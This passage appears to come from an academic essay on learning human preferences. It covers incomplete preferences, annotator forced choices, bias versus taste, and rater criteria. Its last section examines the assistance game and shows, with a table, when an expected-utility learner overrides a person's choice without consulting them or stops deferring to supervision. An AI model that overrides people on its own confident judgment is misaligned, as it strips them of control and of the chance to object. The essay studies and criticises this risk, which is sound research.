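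However, a constructed preference need not be arbitrary. A person can build it from values that stay much the same from one week to the next, and V could then be the preference they would construct with care. This defence works better for some choices than for others. Most people can probably settle how much accuracy they would give up for brevity, but it is less clear that careful thought would reveal a single true price for a mug.

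### Options that a person cannot rank

People who answer inconsistently may also have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments published in 2019 and 2023 in which people had incomplete preferences.

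A small improvement to one option can help to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank two options. If someone values two jobs exactly equally, an extra $100 in salary for one of them should settle the matter. If the person can't rank them, the $100 will probably make no difference.

Suppose A is worth anything from 2 to 6 to a person and B anything from 3 to 5, depending on how they weigh their values. They can't rank the two, and if forced to choose, they might pick each half the time. A Bradley-Terry model would give A and B equal scores and treat the variation as noise. It would therefore predict that improving A by 0.5 raises its share to 62%. But the improved A is worth between 2.5 and 6.5, which still overlaps with B's range, so the person may go on choosing each half the time.

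More votes wouldn't help, because they would only show how people break the deadlock. Correcting the choice makes no sense either, since neither option is right. If the person breaks every deadlock with the same cue, such as choosing whichever option comes first, their choices will look like a steady bias.

Annotators who provide preference data for language models usually have to pick one of two answers, even if they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such annotators will appear irrational to the learner, because they may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. Letting annotators say "I can't compare these" would remove that false sign of irrationality.

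Forcing a choice can do harm even when people are merely indifferent. Gerasimou imagines three residents choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, and the other two like both equally. If everyone has to name one project, the two indifferent residents may both happen to say "playground" and outvote her, although planting trees would have pleased Anna and left the others just as happy.

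### Mistakes about facts

The critics accept that some choices are mistakes. Infante and colleagues agree that a household makes a mistake when it buys the same energy from a supplier that charges more, as often happens when tariffs are complicated. We can identify this mistake without discovering a hidden preference, because we can compare the bills and nearly everyone would rather pay less. The case of the amnesiac with the toasters is equally easy to judge.

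A learner can therefore identify some mistakes without a complete account of V. It only needs to know a fact that the person has wrong and make a modest assumption about what they want. In the rater's case, a learner can check the number of facts in each answer, so it could remove the 1.0 that comes from a false belief and keep the other 0.5. This method doesn't work for the mug, because the sellers and the choosers agree on all the facts.

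*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming that anyone contains a perfect reasoner. It distinguishes procedural rationality, usually understood as how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, usually understood as whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't determine which of his two choices Savage should revise.

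Infante and colleagues recommend a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers, and may need to turn those answers into one consistent set of preferences. That is reasonable as long as the doctor regards the result as a usable simplification and doesn't claim to have found what the patient really wanted. A developer could treat a reward model's scores the same way.

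### What raters are asked to judge

For systems trained on human comparisons, V may be a standard the developer sets rather than the rater's own utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask how good an answer is of its kind, for example how well it follows the user's instructions, rather than what would make the rater's life go best. If a developer has told raters to ignore length, a rater who rewards it is making an error by that standard, even if they enjoy long answers themselves.

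Having a criterion makes some biases much easier to define, though someone still has to justify it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the people affected should negotiate the criterion, and that a general-purpose assistant should follow an agreed ideal of good assistance instead of maximising anyone's preferences. They consider a single score acceptable for narrow tasks, such as maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh correctness against verbosity.

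They also consider informed preferences only a partial solution. A person who has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment may know all the relevant facts and still want things that seem bad for them. Correcting false beliefs with more information doesn't determine which of a person's values, past or present, an assistant should serve.

### When a learner overrides a choice

Treating a preference as a mistake gives a learner a reason to ignore it. Researchers study this risk with the assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or let the person decide whether it should go ahead. According to Benavoli and colleagues, earlier work showed that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational. They prove that when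 people reason imperfectly, a robot will remain under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about their utility.

Such uncertainty may not be enough when it is unclear whether something is a bias or a taste. In the running example, the chooser takes A 38% of the time. A is better by 1 if they have a bias, and B is better by 0.5 if they don't. The table gives the expected utility of four policies, compared with always providing B. In the last column, the learner first tells the chooser the relevant facts, which are assumed to remove any bias but leave a taste unchanged.

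| Learner's confidence that it is a bias | Always provide B | Always provide A | Let the person choose | Inform the person, then let them choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.35 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

At 40%, the learner thinks the person probably prefers B. Without the last policy, it would still provide A every time, because it expects to gain 1 if there is a bias and lose only 0.5 if there isn't. This comparison assumes that the noise is the same size under both explanations. Letting the person choose is never the best policy, because they would choose the same way under either explanation. Informing them first makes the two explanations predict different choices, and it is the best of the four policies when the learner's confidence is between about 21% and 54%.

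Above 54% confidence, a learner that maximises expected utility overrides the person without consulting them. If that confidence comes from a false assumption, such as "length has no value", the person gets the worse option every time and has no chance to object. The calculation also gives no weight to people's control over their own choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include that control in their ideal of a good assistant, which helps people make informed choices and doesn't claim to know which option is better when the options are hard to compare.

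Overriding a choice is paternalistic whether or not the choice was a mistake. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child really enjoys chocolate and hasn't made an error. Calling the child's wish a mistake would make the restriction sound like helping the child get what they wanted. A mistake also doesn't automatically give anyone else the right to correct it. Hausman accepts purified preferences as a way to measure welfare, but he has serious reservations about policies that steer people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, even for their own benefit. He contrasts such policies with rational persuasion.
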